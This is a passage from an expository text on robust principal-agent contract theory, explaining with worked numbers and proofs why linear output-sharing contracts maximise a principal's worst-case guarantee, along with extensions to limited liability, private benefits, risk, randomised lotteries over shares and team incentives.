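| Known action | Average output | Cost | Surplus | $\sqrt{E}-\sqrt{c}$ | Share | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
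| Light work | 64 | 4 | 60 | 6 | 25% | 36 |
| Work | 100 | 25 | 75 | 5 | 50% | 25 |
| Intensive work | 144 | 64 | 80 | 4 | 67% | 16 |

A principal who is sure of all three actions should pay 25% of output. The agent's known payoff is then 12, from light work, and the principal's guarantee is three times that, or 36. Intensive work creates the largest surplus, but the principal would have to pay the agent two thirds of output to make use of it.

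The procedure works because the agent's known payoff is the highest payoff it can get from any single action. The guarantee of a given share is therefore the highest that any one action would support on its own. The principal can find the best share for each action and then compare the resulting guarantees, without considering combinations of actions.

Adding an action to the known list can never reduce the guarantee, since it only rules out some of the possible worst cases. It can reduce the share, as light work does here. In the extreme, the principal may know that the agent can produce something at no cost. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two known actions, one that costs 1 and produces 4 on average and one that costs nothing and produces 5/4. The costly action supports a guarantee of only $(2-1)^2=1$.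 The principal does better to pay nothing, or next to nothing, and rely on the 5/4, even though the costly action would create a surplus of 3.

### The worst action for any contract

The argument so far compares shares only with other shares. To compare them with bonuses, quotas and all other contracts, the principal needs to find the guarantee of an arbitrary contract. In Carroll's method, the principal works out the agent's known payoff under the contract, then finds the costless action that pays the agent exactly this amount on average and leaves the principal with as little as possible. The principal's payoff from that action is the guarantee, apart from some special cases that matter only for contracts no better than paying nothing.

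Take a bonus of $b$ for any positive output, so that the agent earns the same for 100 as for 200. An agent who works collects it three quarters of the time, and its known payoff is $3b/4-25$. The worst new action never yields 200, because the principal would keep more from it than from 100 for the same payment. It yields 100 just often enough to match the agent's known payoff, which means with probability $3/4-25/b$, and otherwise yields 0. The guarantee is

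$$(100-b)\left(\frac34-\frac{25}{b}\right).$$

It is highest at a bonus of about 57.7, where it equals about 13.4. The action responsible is a costless 32% chance of 100.

Carroll uses a picture to explain why a linear contract does better. Output is on the horizontal axis and payment is on the vertical axis, with a mark for what the contract pays at each output. For the bonus of 57.7, the marks are at (0, 0), (100, 57.7) and (200, 57.7). An action mixes these outcomes, so its average output and average payment give a point in the triangle between the three marks. Work is the point (100, 43.3).

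The agent will take only actions that pay it at least its known payoff, 18.3, so only points on or above the horizontal line at that height remain possible. The principal's payoff at each point is the horizontal coordinate minus the vertical one. Among the remaining points, this payoff is lowest where the line meets the left edge of the triangle, at (31.7, 18.3), and the principal gets 13.4 there.

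Extending that left edge gives a straight line from the origin through (100, 57.7), which reaches a height of 115.5 at an output of 200. This line supports the triangle, meaning that it touches the edge and no part of the triangle lies above it. The line is also a contract that pays 57.7% of output. It pays the same as the bonus at outputs of 0 and 100, and twice as much at 200.

The higher payment at 200 improves the guarantee. It adds 14.4 to the agent's expected pay from working, which yields 200 a quarter of the time, but nothing to the expected pay from an action that yields only 0 or 100. A bad action must therefore have a higher chance of yielding 100 before the agent would choose it over working, and the guarantee rises from 13.4 to 24.0. Lowering the share from 57.7% to 50% adds the remaining 1.0.

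### Why no contract guarantees more

The same construction works for any contract. Carroll proves this with the separating hyperplane theorem, which gives the line. Kambhampati and colleagues give a shorter proof using linear programming, the theory of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

Number the possible outputs $0=y_1<y_2<\dots<y_n$, and let $w_i$ be the payment at $y_i$. Only the action that the agent ends up taking affects the principal, so it is enough to consider one new action at a time. The guarantee of the contract $w$ is then the smallest value of

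$$\sum_i \pi_i(y_i-w_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\pi_i w_i-c\;\ge\; U_0(w),$$

where the $\pi_i$ are the new action's probabilities and $c\ge 0$ is its cost. The constraint ensures that the agent is willing to take the new action. Kambhampati and colleagues assume that the agent resolves ties against the principal, so willingness is enough. Carroll assumes the opposite, which changes the guarantee only for the contract that pays nothing.

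Next, suppose that two numbers $\lambda\ge0$ and $\mu$ satisfy

$$y_i-w_i\;\ge\;\lambda w_i+\mu\qquad\text{at every output } y_i .$$

The left side is what the principal keeps. Average both sides over any action that the agent might take. The agent's average payment is at least $U_0(w)$, so the principal's average payoff is at least $\lambda U_0(w)+\mu$. Every such pair of numbers thus proves a minimum for the principal. The duality theorem of linear programming adds that some pair, $\lambda^*$ and $\mu^*$, proves the best possible one, so that

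$$V_P(w)=\lambda^*U_0(w)+\mu^* .$$

The guarantee of any contract, whatever its shape, comes from a linear inequality between what the principal keeps and what it pays. For the bonus of 57.7, $\lambda^*$ is 0.73 and $\mu^*$ is 0. The principal keeps exactly 0.73 times what it pays when output is 100 and much more than that when output is 200.

The proof then removes this slack. Define a new contract that makes the inequality exact at every output:

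$$\hat w_i=\frac{y_i-\mu^*}{1+\lambda^*}.$$

Rearranging the inequality gives $\hat w_i\ge w_i$ everywhere. The new contract therefore never pays less than the old one. It respects limited liability, and the agent's known payoff under it is at least as high as before. Since the inequality still holds, the earlier argument applies to the new contract as well:

$$V_P(\hat w)\;\ge\;\lambda^*U_0(\hat w)+\mu^*\;\ge\;\lambda^*U_0(w)+\mu^*\;=\;V_P(w).$$

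The new contract is affine. Its constant, $-\mu^*/(1+\lambda^*)$, is the payment at zero output, so it cannot be negative. The agent receives this constant whichever action it takes, so removing it doesn't change the agent's choices and saves the principal money. The resulting contract is linear, with share $1/(1+\lambda^*)$, and guarantees at least as much as the contract the proof started from. The best linear contract, given by the square-root formula, therefore has the highest guarantee of all contracts.

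Making the inequality exact raises the agent's pay wherever the old contract left slack. This doesn't lower the principal's guarantee, which depends on the ratio between the two payoffs and on the agent's payoff from its known actions. The change keeps the ratio the same and can only raise the agent's known payoff.

The proof also assumes that the possible unknown actions include the one at the worst point in the picture. If the principal could rule that action out, the line might not give the true worst case.

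Carroll's appendix has another proof, suggested by the economist Lucas Maestri. It takes any contract $w$ and the known action the agent would choose under it, then replaces $w$ with the linear contract that pays the same on average for that action. Suppose that under the linear contract the agent switches to an unknown action that produces less on average, say 60% as much. Another possible action costs the agent the same as this unknown action, but copies the known action's output with probability 60% and produces nothing otherwise. Under $w$, this second action pays the agent at least as much as the first does under the linear contract, so the agent would take it, and the principal would be no better off than under the linear contract. So for every unknown action that hurts the principal under the linear contract, there is one that is at least as bad for the principal under $w$.

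Maestri's argument is quicker, but Carroll prefers the supporting-line argument because it extends to contracts that depend on several measurements, where it is unclear how to dilute an action to match all of them.

Both proofs start from a given contract and find a bad action for that contract. Carroll proves that when the best share is positive, no single set of actions would hold the principal to 25 whatever contract it offered. Against the half share, the worst addition is a costless action that produces slightly more than 50 on average. But if the principal knew that the agent had this action, it could pay almost nothing and keep about 50. The guarantee is low because the principal must choose a contract without knowing which extra actions the agent has. This is also why choosing at random among contracts can raise the guarantee.

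### What other shapes guarantee

The theorem ranks the best linear contract first but doesn't show how much worse the others are. This is quick to check in the running example.

For a contract that pays nothing at zero output, let $s$ be the largest fraction of output that it pays at any level. The worst action produces either that level of output or nothing. At that level the principal keeps $(1-s)/s$ for each unit it pays, just as under a linear contract with share $s$. At other levels the agent gets less than the fraction $s$, as if part of the output did not count. For example, if output can be 0, 100 or 200, a fixed bonus for any positive output pays for 200 as if it were 100, and a bonus paid only at 200 pays for 100 as if it were 0.

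Let $x$ be the average output of work when counted in this way. The best contract of a given shape then guarantees

$$\left(\sqrt{x}-\sqrt{25}\right)^2 .$$

This is the formula for a linear contract with $x$ in place of the true average of 100. The table gives the best contract for each of five shapes. The tapering commission pays half the rate on output above 100 that it pays on output below 100, and the accelerating commission pays four times as much for an output of 200 as for an output of 100.

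| Contract | Pay at 100 | Pay at 200 | Output counted | Worst costless action | Guarantee | Payoff if there are no unknown actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half share | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50% chance of 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Tapering commission | 53.5 | 80.2 | 87.5 | 41% chance of 100 | 19.0 | 53.2 |
| Accelerating commission | 28.9 | 115.5 | 75 | 16% chance of 200 | 13.4 | 56.7 |
| Bonus for any positive output | 57.7 | 57.7 | 75 | 32% chance of 100 | 13.4 | 56.7 |
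| Bonus at 200 only | 0 | 141.4 | 50 | 7% chance of 200 | 4.3 | 64.6 |

Under the half share, any other costless action with an average output of 50 would be as bad as the one in the table.

A contract can fail if pay curves away from a straight line in either direction. If pay rises too slowly at the top, the agent earns too little for the high outputs that work sometimes produces, and an action with a modest chance of producing 100 can compete with work. If pay rises too fast, the agent earns too little for ordinary output, and an action with a slim chance of producing 200 can compete. The software salespeople Larkin studied exploited accelerating commissions of this second type through timing, but here the weakness appears even when the agent acts only once.

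The schemes rank in opposite orders in the last two columns. The bonus at 200 leaves the principal the most if the list of actions is complete and the least if it isn't. A moderate taper reduces the guarantee by about a quarter, so the theorem needn't stop a principal who has another reason to taper the commission. The bonus at 200 reduces the guarantee by more than four fifths. These proportions are specific to this example and would change with the cost of work and the spread of its output.

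### When every best contract is linear

Carroll's theorem says that some linear contract is among the best, but other contracts can tie with it. Suppose work still costs 25 but always produces 100. The half share still guarantees 25, because the average output is unchanged. A flat bonus of 50 for any positive output also guarantees 25. The two contracts differ only at 200, which work never produces, so the agent's known payoff is the same under both. The principal could pay anything from 0 to 100 for an output of 200 without changing the guarantee.

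Such ties disappear if every known action, other than idling at no cost, gives every possible output some chance of occurring. Carroll calls this the full-support condition. Under it, every contract with the highest guarantee is linear.

If the original contract is not already a straight line, the replacement built in the proof pays strictly more at some output. When the known action has full support, it sometimes produces that output, so the agent's known payoff rises, and so does the guarantee. The original contract therefore cannot have been the best. Adding a constant payment to a fixed share does not help either, because removing it raises the guarantee by the same amount.

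In the running example, work can produce all three outputs, so the condition holds and the half share is the only contract that guarantees 25. The condition is easy to meet when luck can push output to any level, but harder when some outputs can't result from any action the principal knows about. In that case, a linear contract is still one of the best, but the theorem gives the principal no reason to insist on a contract that is linear over the whole range of outputs.

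### Earlier arguments for the same rule

Carroll calls his main result mathematically simple and finds it surprising that it did not appear much earlier, though parts of it had. In 1998 the economist Peter Diamond studied an agent who chooses between low and high effort and can then, at no extra cost, pick any distribution of output with the average that goes with that effort. A linear contract is optimal in this model too, for a similar reason. When the agent can rearrange output freely, only a linear rule ties the principal's expected profit to the agent's expected pay. But Diamond's principal knows what the agent can do, and many other contracts are equally good.

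Chassang (2011), in *Calibrated Incentive Contracts*, a draft of an article that appeared in *Econometrica* in 2013, had already derived the lower bound for a fixed share. The setting is an investor who hires a manager for many periods. The manager can spend money or effort on information and then decides how to invest. Chassang's benchmark contract pays the manager a share $\alpha$ of the difference between what the manager's investments earn and what the investor would have earned alone. If spending $\hat c$ on information can bring in an extra return of $R(\hat c)$, the investor gets at least

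$$(1-\alpha)\left(R(\hat c)-\frac{\hat c}{\alpha}\right).$$

This is Carroll's guarantee, with the extra return in place of output. Chassang finds a square-root share as well. If the investor knows only that, under the most efficient plan, the manager's costs are at most a fraction $\rho$ of the extra return, then the best share is $\sqrt{\rho}$. It secures at least

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}}{1+\sqrt{\rho}}$$

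of the surplus that the most efficient plan would create. No other contract secures a larger fraction, even if it depends on the whole history of results. For $\rho=1/4$, the share is a half and the fraction is a third. The running example has the same cost ratio and gives the same numbers, a half share and 25 out of 75.

Like Hurwicz and Shapiro, Chassang measures success as a fraction of the surplus because the available surplus could be tiny. Chassang proves by calculation that no contract can beat the best fixed share on this measure, whereas Carroll shows how to turn a given contract into a better linear one.

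Chassang also proves that when the manager receives a fixed share of the extra return, the manager's expected pay is positive exactly when the investor comes out ahead, even if the manager follows a foolish strategy. Only linear contracts have this property in every environment.

The benchmark contract can require the manager to pay the investor, which Carroll's model rules out. A manager with a 20% share who does worse than the investor would have done alone must pay back 20% of the shortfall. Chassang therefore replaces it with a contract that never charges the manager. This contract suspends pay when the manager has received more than the agreed share of the gains so far, and it adjusts how much of the investor's money the manager controls based on past results. With a slightly higher share for the manager, it comes close to the benchmark's performance, and the remaining loss per period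 over $N$ periods shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

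## Checking the conditions behind the guarantee

In the running example, the half share guarantees the principal 25 only if several assumptions hold. When one fails, the principal can sometimes fix the contract by changing the share or adding a term. In other cases, a linear contract is no longer the best choice, or no contract guarantees anything.

### Can the agent pay for the job?

In the proof, limited liability prevents the constant in the contract from being negative. Without it, the principal in the running example could rent the job to the agent for a fee of 75. The agent would accept because it could break even on average by working, and the principal would keep the 75 whatever the agent did next. As Carroll points out, no contract can guarantee more, because the known actions may be the only ones and they create a surplus of only 75.

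Many agents could pay something, but not the full price. Carroll's theorem still holds if the minimum payment is negative. The best contract is then a share of output minus the largest fee the agent can pay, provided the agent still expects to gain from taking the job.

| Largest fee the agent can pay | Best share | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 10 | 50% | 35 |
| 25 | 50% | 50 |
| 50 | 75% | 66.7 |
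| 75 | 100% | 75 |

If the fee is at most 25, the principal collects it on top of the old guarantee. With a higher fee, an agent on a half share would expect to lose money, so the agent's share has to rise with the fee.

The principal should check whether the agent could pay up front, post a bond or absorb a loss. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, concede that limited liability may be less natural between firms than in contracts with individuals.

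Yet firms that could afford a fixed price often share revenue. Carroll and Bolte (2023), in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, explain this by the need to motivate the principal as well as the agent. A franchisor that sold its whole interest for a fixed fee would have no reason to keep advertising the brand. Their basic model has no limited liability, but the agent can produce nothing until the principal supplies a costly input. Under the best contract, the agent pays a fixed fee and receives a constant share of output, which is as high as it can be while leaving the principal willing to supply the input. If the input costs 10 in the running example, the agent gets about 86% of output and pays a fee of about 61. In the worst case, the principal's 14% just covers the input, so its guarantee equals the fee.

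The agent may also have a better offer elsewhere. Suppose it will take the job only if it expects at least 40. The half share gives it 25, so the principal could add a salary of 15, which would cut the guarantee from 25 to 10. Raising the share to 65% also gives the agent 40 but leaves a guarantee of 21.5. Carroll proves that a principal in this position should always raise the share rather than pay a salary. A salary doesn't affect which action the agent chooses, but a larger share does. With a 65% share, a costless action must produce at least 61.5 on average before the agent prefers it to working, compared with 50 under the half share.

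### How different from work can an unknown action be?

The theorem holds even if the agent has at most one unknown action, since only the action the agent takes affects the principal. Carroll shows that the principal doesn't need a single list of known actions either. Suppose the principal is sure that the agent can do either work or light work, but doesn't know which. In the earlier table, light work costs 4 and produces 64 on average. For each share, the principal must then rely on the lower of the two known payoffs. The best choice is a half share, which guarantees 25. A principal who was sure of both actions could offer a quarter share and guarantee itself 36.

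The theorem depends on the richness assumption, which is that the one unknown action can take almost any form. Without it, the worst action might lie inside the triangle in Carroll's picture rather than on its edge, and there would be no supporting line to turn into a contract.

Carroll warns that unknown actions merely close to the known ones are not enough to make a linear contract the best. Suppose that every unknown action is a slight variation on work, with the probability of each output within one percentage point of its probability under work and a cost between 24 and 26. The best fixed share is then 25%, which guarantees 73.5, while the bonus of 100 for an output of 200 guarantees 74. The half share guarantees only 49. A principal who chose the half share for fear of exotic actions, when only these variations were possible, would lose far more by overpaying than by using a linear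 contract.

In *Locally robust contracts for moral hazard*, Carroll and Meng (2016) study slight uncertainty about how the agent's actions translate into output. They propose keeping the original contract and refunding a small fraction of the profit to the agent. As the uncertainty shrinks, this is essentially the best adjustment that doesn't depend on the details of the situation.

With the bonus of 100, the principal's profit is 100 whether output is 100 or 200, so a refund of 10% adds 10 to the agent's pay in both cases. If working has a 24% chance of producing 200 rather than 25%, and the chance of producing 0 is one percentage point higher, the original bonus pays 24 on average for work that costs the agent 25, so the agent idles. The refund raises the average pay for working to 31.4, so the agent works and the principal keeps 66.6 on average.

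Walton and Carroll state richness in a form that is easier to check. It requires that if the agent might respond to a contract with a certain distribution of output, it might also respond with any other distribution that has the same average output and pays it at least as much on average. The principal can ask whether the agent could rearrange its results in this way, for example by swapping steady output for a small chance of very high output when the contract pays mostly for high output. A salesperson who chooses customers and discounts has a good deal of this freedom, while someone who tends a machine with a fixed speed has very little.

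Walton and Carroll's theorem also needs the agent to respond sensibly to pay, a condition they call responsiveness. Suppose a new contract pays at least as much as the old one for every distribution the agent might have chosen under the old contract, and no more for some distribution it would not have chosen. The agent must still not choose that distribution under the new contract. A single agent who maximises expected pay minus cost satisfies this condition, but some chains of command do not.

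Responsiveness and richness together make linear contracts optimal. Under a particular weaker form of richness, the best contracts are concave, meaning that the rate of pay can fall but never rise as output increases. Narrower uncertainty can also favour other shapes. In *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, Carroll and Meng (2016) find that a contract with a kink can do better than a linear one if the principal is unsure only about the distribution of a random shock added to the agent's effort.

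### Actions the agent values for their own sake

The guarantee also relies on costs never being negative, which may not hold if the agent gets something out of an action besides pay, such as experience that will help it find another job. If such a private benefit can be worth up to $b$, the agent may settle for a payment of $b$ less than its known payoff, and the guarantee of a fixed share falls to

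$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}(\alpha E-c-b).$$

This is the old formula with $c+b$ in place of $c$. The principal can therefore add $b$ to the cost of every known action and proceed as before, with a share of $\sqrt{(c+b)/E}$.

| Largest private benefit | Best share | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 5 | 55% | 20.5 |
| 25 | 71% | 8.6 |
| 50 | 87% | 1.8 |
| 75 | 100% | 0 |

A principal who ignored a possible benefit of 25 and kept the half share would have no guarantee. Under that contract, the agent could get 25 either by working or by taking an enjoyable action that produces nothing, so the agent might not work.

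No contract guarantees the principal anything once the private benefit can reach 75, the surplus from work. An agent could get this benefit by working as usual, at a cost of 25, and keeping the average output of 100. Even a contract that gave the agent all the output would make honest work only as attractive as keeping the output in this way. Carroll therefore says that the model is unsuitable where private benefits could be very large, as when the agent might steal everything it produces. An agent that can fake the measurement poses a different problem, since the principal then pays for output that doesn't exist.

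Before relying on a guarantee, the principal should estimate the most the agent could gain from the job apart from pay, and compare this with the known surplus.

### Known limits on how cheaply the agent can produce

The worst action against the half share produces about 50 on average at no cost to the agent. Carroll acknowledges that it is unrealistic to let the agent produce large amounts for free, so he considers a principal who knows a minimum cost for each level of average output. A linear contract is still optimal if this minimum is convex, meaning that each further unit of output raises it by at least as much as the one before.

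Suppose each unit of output costs the agent at least 0.1. An action with average output $e$ then costs at least $0.1e$, and it can tempt an agent with share $\alpha$ away from work only if

$$(\alpha-0.1)\,e\ \ge\ 100\alpha-25 .$$

The smallest such $e$ is the worst case. The best share falls from 50% to 47%, and the guarantee rises from 25 to 31.5. If the principal kept the share at 50%, the guarantee would still be 31.25, so knowing the minimum cost improves the guarantee much more than it changes the contract.

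The minimum cost may also depend on other things that the principal observes. Carroll writes the observed quantities as $z_1,\dots,z_k$, one of which is output, and lets the minimum be any convex function of their averages. The best contract is then affine in all of them:

$$w=\alpha_1z_1+\dots+\alpha_kz_k+\beta .$$

For example, suppose the principal can record the agent's hours and knows that each hour costs the agent at least 2. Work takes 10 hours. The best contract pays a quarter of output plus 1.5 per hour. It guarantees the principal 45, compared with 25 for the best contract based on output alone.

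Under this contract, work pays the agent 25 from output and 15 for its hours, which leaves it 15 after costs. A costless action that takes no time must produce at least 60 on average to match this, and the principal keeps three quarters of that output. The agent gains nothing by padding its hours, since each extra hour costs it at least 2 and pays 1.5. Because the hourly pay makes work more attractive than quick, low-cost alternatives, the principal can give the agent a much smaller share of output. This depends on an honest record of hours and a correct minimum cost per hour.

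The same theorem can lead to a contract that is not linear in output. Carroll's example is a principal who knows that steady output is expensive to produce but that the agent may be able to reach the same average more cheaply with a higher variance. The minimum cost has the form

$$h(\text{average output})-\kappa\times\text{variance},$$

where $h$ is convex and $\kappa$ is positive, except that it cannot fall below zero. The variance depends on the average of $y^2$, so the principal can treat $y^2$ as a second observed quantity. An optimal contract is then quadratic in output. One would expect the squared term to be a deduction, since this makes volatile output less rewarding to an agent who can produce it cheaply.

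Kambhampati and colleagues note that when output has several dimensions, the contract should be linear in the output's value to the principal. If the principal values one product at 3 per unit and another at 5, the agent would be paid the same fraction of those values for each unit produced.

### Ties and attitudes to risk

Carroll justifies breaking ties in the principal's favour by treating the contract as a payment rule plus a recommended action, which an indifferent agent has no reason to ignore. Kambhampati and colleagues assume the opposite, which matters only when the principal's best option is to pay nothing and rely on something the agent can produce at no cost. An agent who breaks ties against the principal would then produce nothing, so the principal must offer a tiny share. A smaller share would always be slightly better, so there is no best contract, but the principal can get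 a guarantee as close as desired to Carroll's.

Risk neutrality matters more. Carroll reports that if either party dislikes risk and the principal knows both parties' attitudes to risk, the best contract is affine in utility, meaning that the agent's utility from its pay is a straight-line function of the principal's utility from what it keeps. The contract may be curved when measured in money.

For example, suppose that the principal is risk neutral and the agent's utility from a payment $w$ is $\sqrt w$. A contract of this kind could set

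$$y-w=10\sqrt w .$$

The contract pays 38 when output is 100 and 100 when output is 200, so the agent's share rises from 38% to 50%. Extra money matters less to this agent the more it already has, so its pay must rise proportionally faster than output to keep its utility linearly related to the principal's. A principal who knows nothing about the agent's attitude to risk cannot work out this contract.

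### When the odds of the known actions are uncertain

Carroll's principal may not know all the agent's actions, but knows the exact probabilities of the results of each action it knows. In *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts*, Dumav and Khan (2019) instead assume that both parties know all the actions and their costs, but consider a set of output distributions possible for each action. The agent may have more precise beliefs than the principal. Each judges a contract by the worst distribution it considers possible.

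Under a nonlinear contract, the worst case for the agent may differ from the worst case for the principal. Suppose an action might yield either 100 for certain or an equal chance of 0 or 200, and the contract pays the agent a bonus of 100 when output is 200. The certain output is worse for the agent because it never earns the bonus. The uncertain output is worse for the principal, who keeps only 50 on average instead of 100. Under a fixed share, both parties care only about average output, so the same distribution is always worst for both.

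Dumav and Khan's formula for the agent's share is the same square root, but with $E$ replaced by the lowest average output the principal considers possible. If work might average as little as 81 rather than 100, the share rises from 50% to 56% and the guarantee falls from 25 to 16. They note that the argument may fail if the principal is better informed than the agent, as when an experienced employer hires a novice.

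They also go too far in stating that some linear contract is optimal however slight the imprecision, as long as the parties consider more than one distribution possible for each action. The textbook example with outputs of 0, 1 and 7 is a counterexample when both parties believe that each probability may be off by up to one percentage point. A payment of 3.2 for an output of 7, and nothing for 0 or 1, still makes the cautious agent choose the better action and guarantees the principal about 3.3, while no fixed share guarantees as much as 3. Carroll and Meng's result on slight uncertainty also suggests that the claim is too strong, since a small refund is then enough to protect a finely tuned contract.

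Dumav and Khan's extension to an agent who dislikes risk is also doubtful. Its proof replaces the original contract with a nearly flat wage but doesn't show that the agent would still work for that wage. The square-root share is still a safe choice for risk-neutral parties when the odds are imprecise, because the agent's known payoff in the worst case guarantees the principal a minimum payoff.

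## Randomising, offering a menu, and rewarding groups

In the running example, no single contract guarantees the principal more than 25. A principal who draws the agent's share at random can guarantee about 38, as long as the agent's possible actions do not depend on the draw.

### A coin toss between two shares

Economists often picture the worst case as the choice of an imaginary opponent, called Nature, who picks the agent's action set to hurt the principal. If the agent's share is half, Nature adds a costless action that produces just over 50 on average. If the share is 40%, a costless action that produces 37.5 is enough, because working is then worth only 15 to the agent.

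Suppose the principal tosses a coin between the two shares, and the agent sees the result before it acts. Nature must fix the action set before the toss. If it adds both actions, the agent takes the one that produces 50 whichever share comes up, since both are costless and the agent prefers a share of more output. The principal keeps 50% or 60% of that output with equal probability, which averages 27.5.

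Nature could make the better action costly enough that an agent with a 40% share would no longer want it, but the action must then produce more to attract an agent with a half share. If it costs 10, it must produce 70, and the worst action an agent with a 40% share will then take is a costless one that produces 45. The principal would average 31, which is more than the 27.5 she averages when both actions are costless, so the coin toss guarantees 27.5. A toss between 50% and 30% guarantees 30.

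Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that randomising improves on the best fixed share whenever that share is above zero. A coin toss between that share and a slightly lower one reduces the agent's average pay without reducing output in the worst case. The result extends to agents who dislike risk, but it needs limited liability. Without it, the principal can rent out the job for a fixed fee, and no lottery can improve on that.

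### The best lottery

Kambhampati and colleagues found the best lottery over contracts, after first proving that it needs only linear ones. This doesn't follow directly from the theorem for a single contract, because an action that Nature adds to counter one contract is also available under the others. Changing one contract can therefore affect what Nature can do against the rest.

For each contract in the lottery, Nature needs an action that the agent will prefer, under that contract, to the actions meant for the others. Nature therefore has to guard against the agent being tempted by an action meant for another contract, and the proof shows that these temptations need not form a cycle. For example, if two equally likely contracts each made the agent prefer the action meant for the other, Nature could swap the actions. Total surplus would stay the same, but the agent would get more of it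 and the principal less.

At least one contract therefore has an action that does not tempt the agent under any other contract. The principal can replace this contract with a linear one, much as in the proof for a single contract, and then repeat the step, each time choosing a contract whose action tempts the agent only under contracts that are already linear. These replacements leave the probabilities unchanged and never lower the guarantee.

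The best lottery draws a share between 0 and an upper limit $\alpha^*$. The probability that the share is at most $\alpha$ is

$$G(\alpha)=\frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-\alpha^*)}.$$

To see what it guarantees, let $e(\alpha)$ be the average output of the action the agent takes at share $\alpha$, and let $U_0(\alpha)$ be the agent's known payoff at that share.

1. When the share rises by a small amount $d\alpha$, the agent's payoff rises by $e(\alpha)\,d\alpha$. At a share of zero its payoff is at most zero. Its payoff at $\alpha^*$ is therefore at most the area under $e(\alpha)$ between 0 and $\alpha^*$.
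2. The agent can always fall back on a known action, so this area is at least $U_0(\alpha^*)$.
3. The lottery's probability density at $\alpha$ is 1 divided by $(1-\alpha)\times(-\ln(1-\alpha^*))$. The principal keeps $(1-\alpha)e(\alpha)$ at that share, so the factor $1-\alpha$ cancels. Its average payoff is the area divided by $-\ln(1-\alpha^*)$.

The principal can therefore count on at least

$$\frac{U_0(\alpha^*)}{-\ln(1-\alpha^*)},$$

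and it chooses $\alpha^*$ to make this as large as possible. A fixed share ties the principal's payoff to the agent's at that one share. The lottery ties the principal's average payoff to everything the agent gains as the share rises from 0 to $\alpha^*$.

Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, reached the same lottery independently. They show that with one known action, of cost $c$ and average output $E$, the upper limit solves

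$$\alpha^*+(1-\alpha^*)\ln(1-\alpha^*)=\frac{c}{E},$$

and the guarantee is $(1-\alpha^*)E$. In the running example, $\alpha^*$ is about 0.618 and the guarantee about 38.2. To carry out the draw, the principal can pick a number $u$ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and pay the share $1-0.382^u$.

The average share is 36%, below the 50% share that is best without a lottery. About 30% of draws fall below 25%, where the agent would rather idle than work, and about 28% are above 50%. The next table shows how the gain depends on the cost of work when average output is 100.

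| Cost of work | Best fixed share | Guarantee | Highest share in the lottery | Guarantee of the lottery | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 81 | 14% | 86.2 | 1.06 |
| 25 | 50% | 25 | 62% | 38.2 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 80% | 4 | 89% | 11.3 | 2.8 |
| 81 | 90% | 1 | 95% | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The ratio grows without limit as the cost approaches output, though both guarantees shrink towards zero.

A lottery can also make costly work worth encouraging when a fixed share cannot. In the earlier example from Kambhampati and colleagues, the agent can produce an average of either 4 at a cost of 1, or 5/4 at no cost. Without a lottery, the principal pays next to nothing and gets only 5/4. The best lottery guarantees the principal 1.530. Its highest share is 0.618, as in the running example, because the cost is again a quarter of output. The agent also gains, because it almost always receives a positive share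 instead of practically nothing. If the costless action produced more than 1.530, a lottery would not help the principal, who would again pay next to nothing.

### Commitment and menus

The principal cannot guarantee more than 38.2 in the running example, even with a lottery over nonlinear contracts. To prove such limits, Kambhampati and colleagues construct one action set that is bad for every contract at once. In the running example, the agent can produce up to 38.2 at no cost, and more at a rising cost:

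| Average output | Lowest cost | Share at which the agent chooses it | What the principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.2 | 0 | 0% | 38.2 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 24% | 38.2 |
| 75 | 11.0 | 49% | 38.2 |
| 100 | 25 | 62% | 38.2 |

The last row is the known action, so the agent could have this set of actions. At an average output of $e$, one more unit costs the agent $1-38.2/e$. The agent can also scale back any action by mixing it with a chance of producing nothing. To prevent this, the contract must pay at least $e$ times that marginal cost, which is $e-38.2$. This leaves the principal at most 38.2, whatever the shape of the contract.

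A principal who expects this action set does not need to commit to the lottery, because every share it might draw leaves it with the same 38.2 and it would gain nothing by drawing again. This does not hold for a principal who applies the maxmin criterion again after the draw. If it drew a share of 20%, which guarantees nothing by itself, it would want to switch to the half share and would lose the benefit of the lottery. In practice, it may therefore need to let someone else make the draw.

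The principal can also offer a menu of contracts, since the agent knows its own actions and its choice might reveal something useful about them. If every contract on the menu pays a fixed share, the agent takes the largest share whatever its actions. Carroll proved that without a lottery, menus do not improve the guarantee, whatever contracts they contain. Menus do not help with a lottery either, because the agent will pick some contract from any menu, and no contract leaves the principal more than 38.2 against the action set in the table.

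### Does the draw come before or after the actions?

If Nature chooses the action set after seeing which share was drawn, a lottery guarantees only the average of what its shares guarantee separately, which can never exceed the guarantee of the best fixed share. In the running example, the lottery that guarantees 38.2 would then guarantee 14.7, about 10 less than the half share guarantees.

Whether the agent's options should be treated as settled before or after the share is drawn depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that if the principal doesn't know which agent it will get, or what that agent's technology allows, drawing a share at random just before offering the contract should not change the agent or the technology. A lottery should help in such cases. It may not help if someone else can shape the agent's options after learning the share, such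 as a customer who offers the salesperson a side deal suited to the current commission.

Decision theorists also disagree about whether randomising can protect against this kind of uncertainty. Howard Raiffa suggested in 1961 that it could. Kambhampati cites later work by Kota Saito, who argues that a person may reasonably believe it cannot. Someone with that belief should use the best fixed share.

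The agent must also learn its share before it acts. If the principal drew the share afterwards, a risk-neutral agent would care only about the average, and the lottery would be equivalent to a fixed share of 36%, with a guarantee of about 19.

### Teams

A principal who rewards several agents must consider unknown actions that help one agent at another's expense. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) extends Carroll's model to this case. The agents know all the actions each of them can take, but the principal knows only some of them.

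The working-paper version, Dai and Toikka (2017), starts with a tournament in which the more productive of two agents wins a bonus. Suppose each agent can also sabotage the other without any effort, by taking credit for the other's work or refusing to help. An agent who sabotages is sure to beat one who works normally, so the only equilibrium is for both to sabotage. They then produce nothing, and the principal still pays the bonus.

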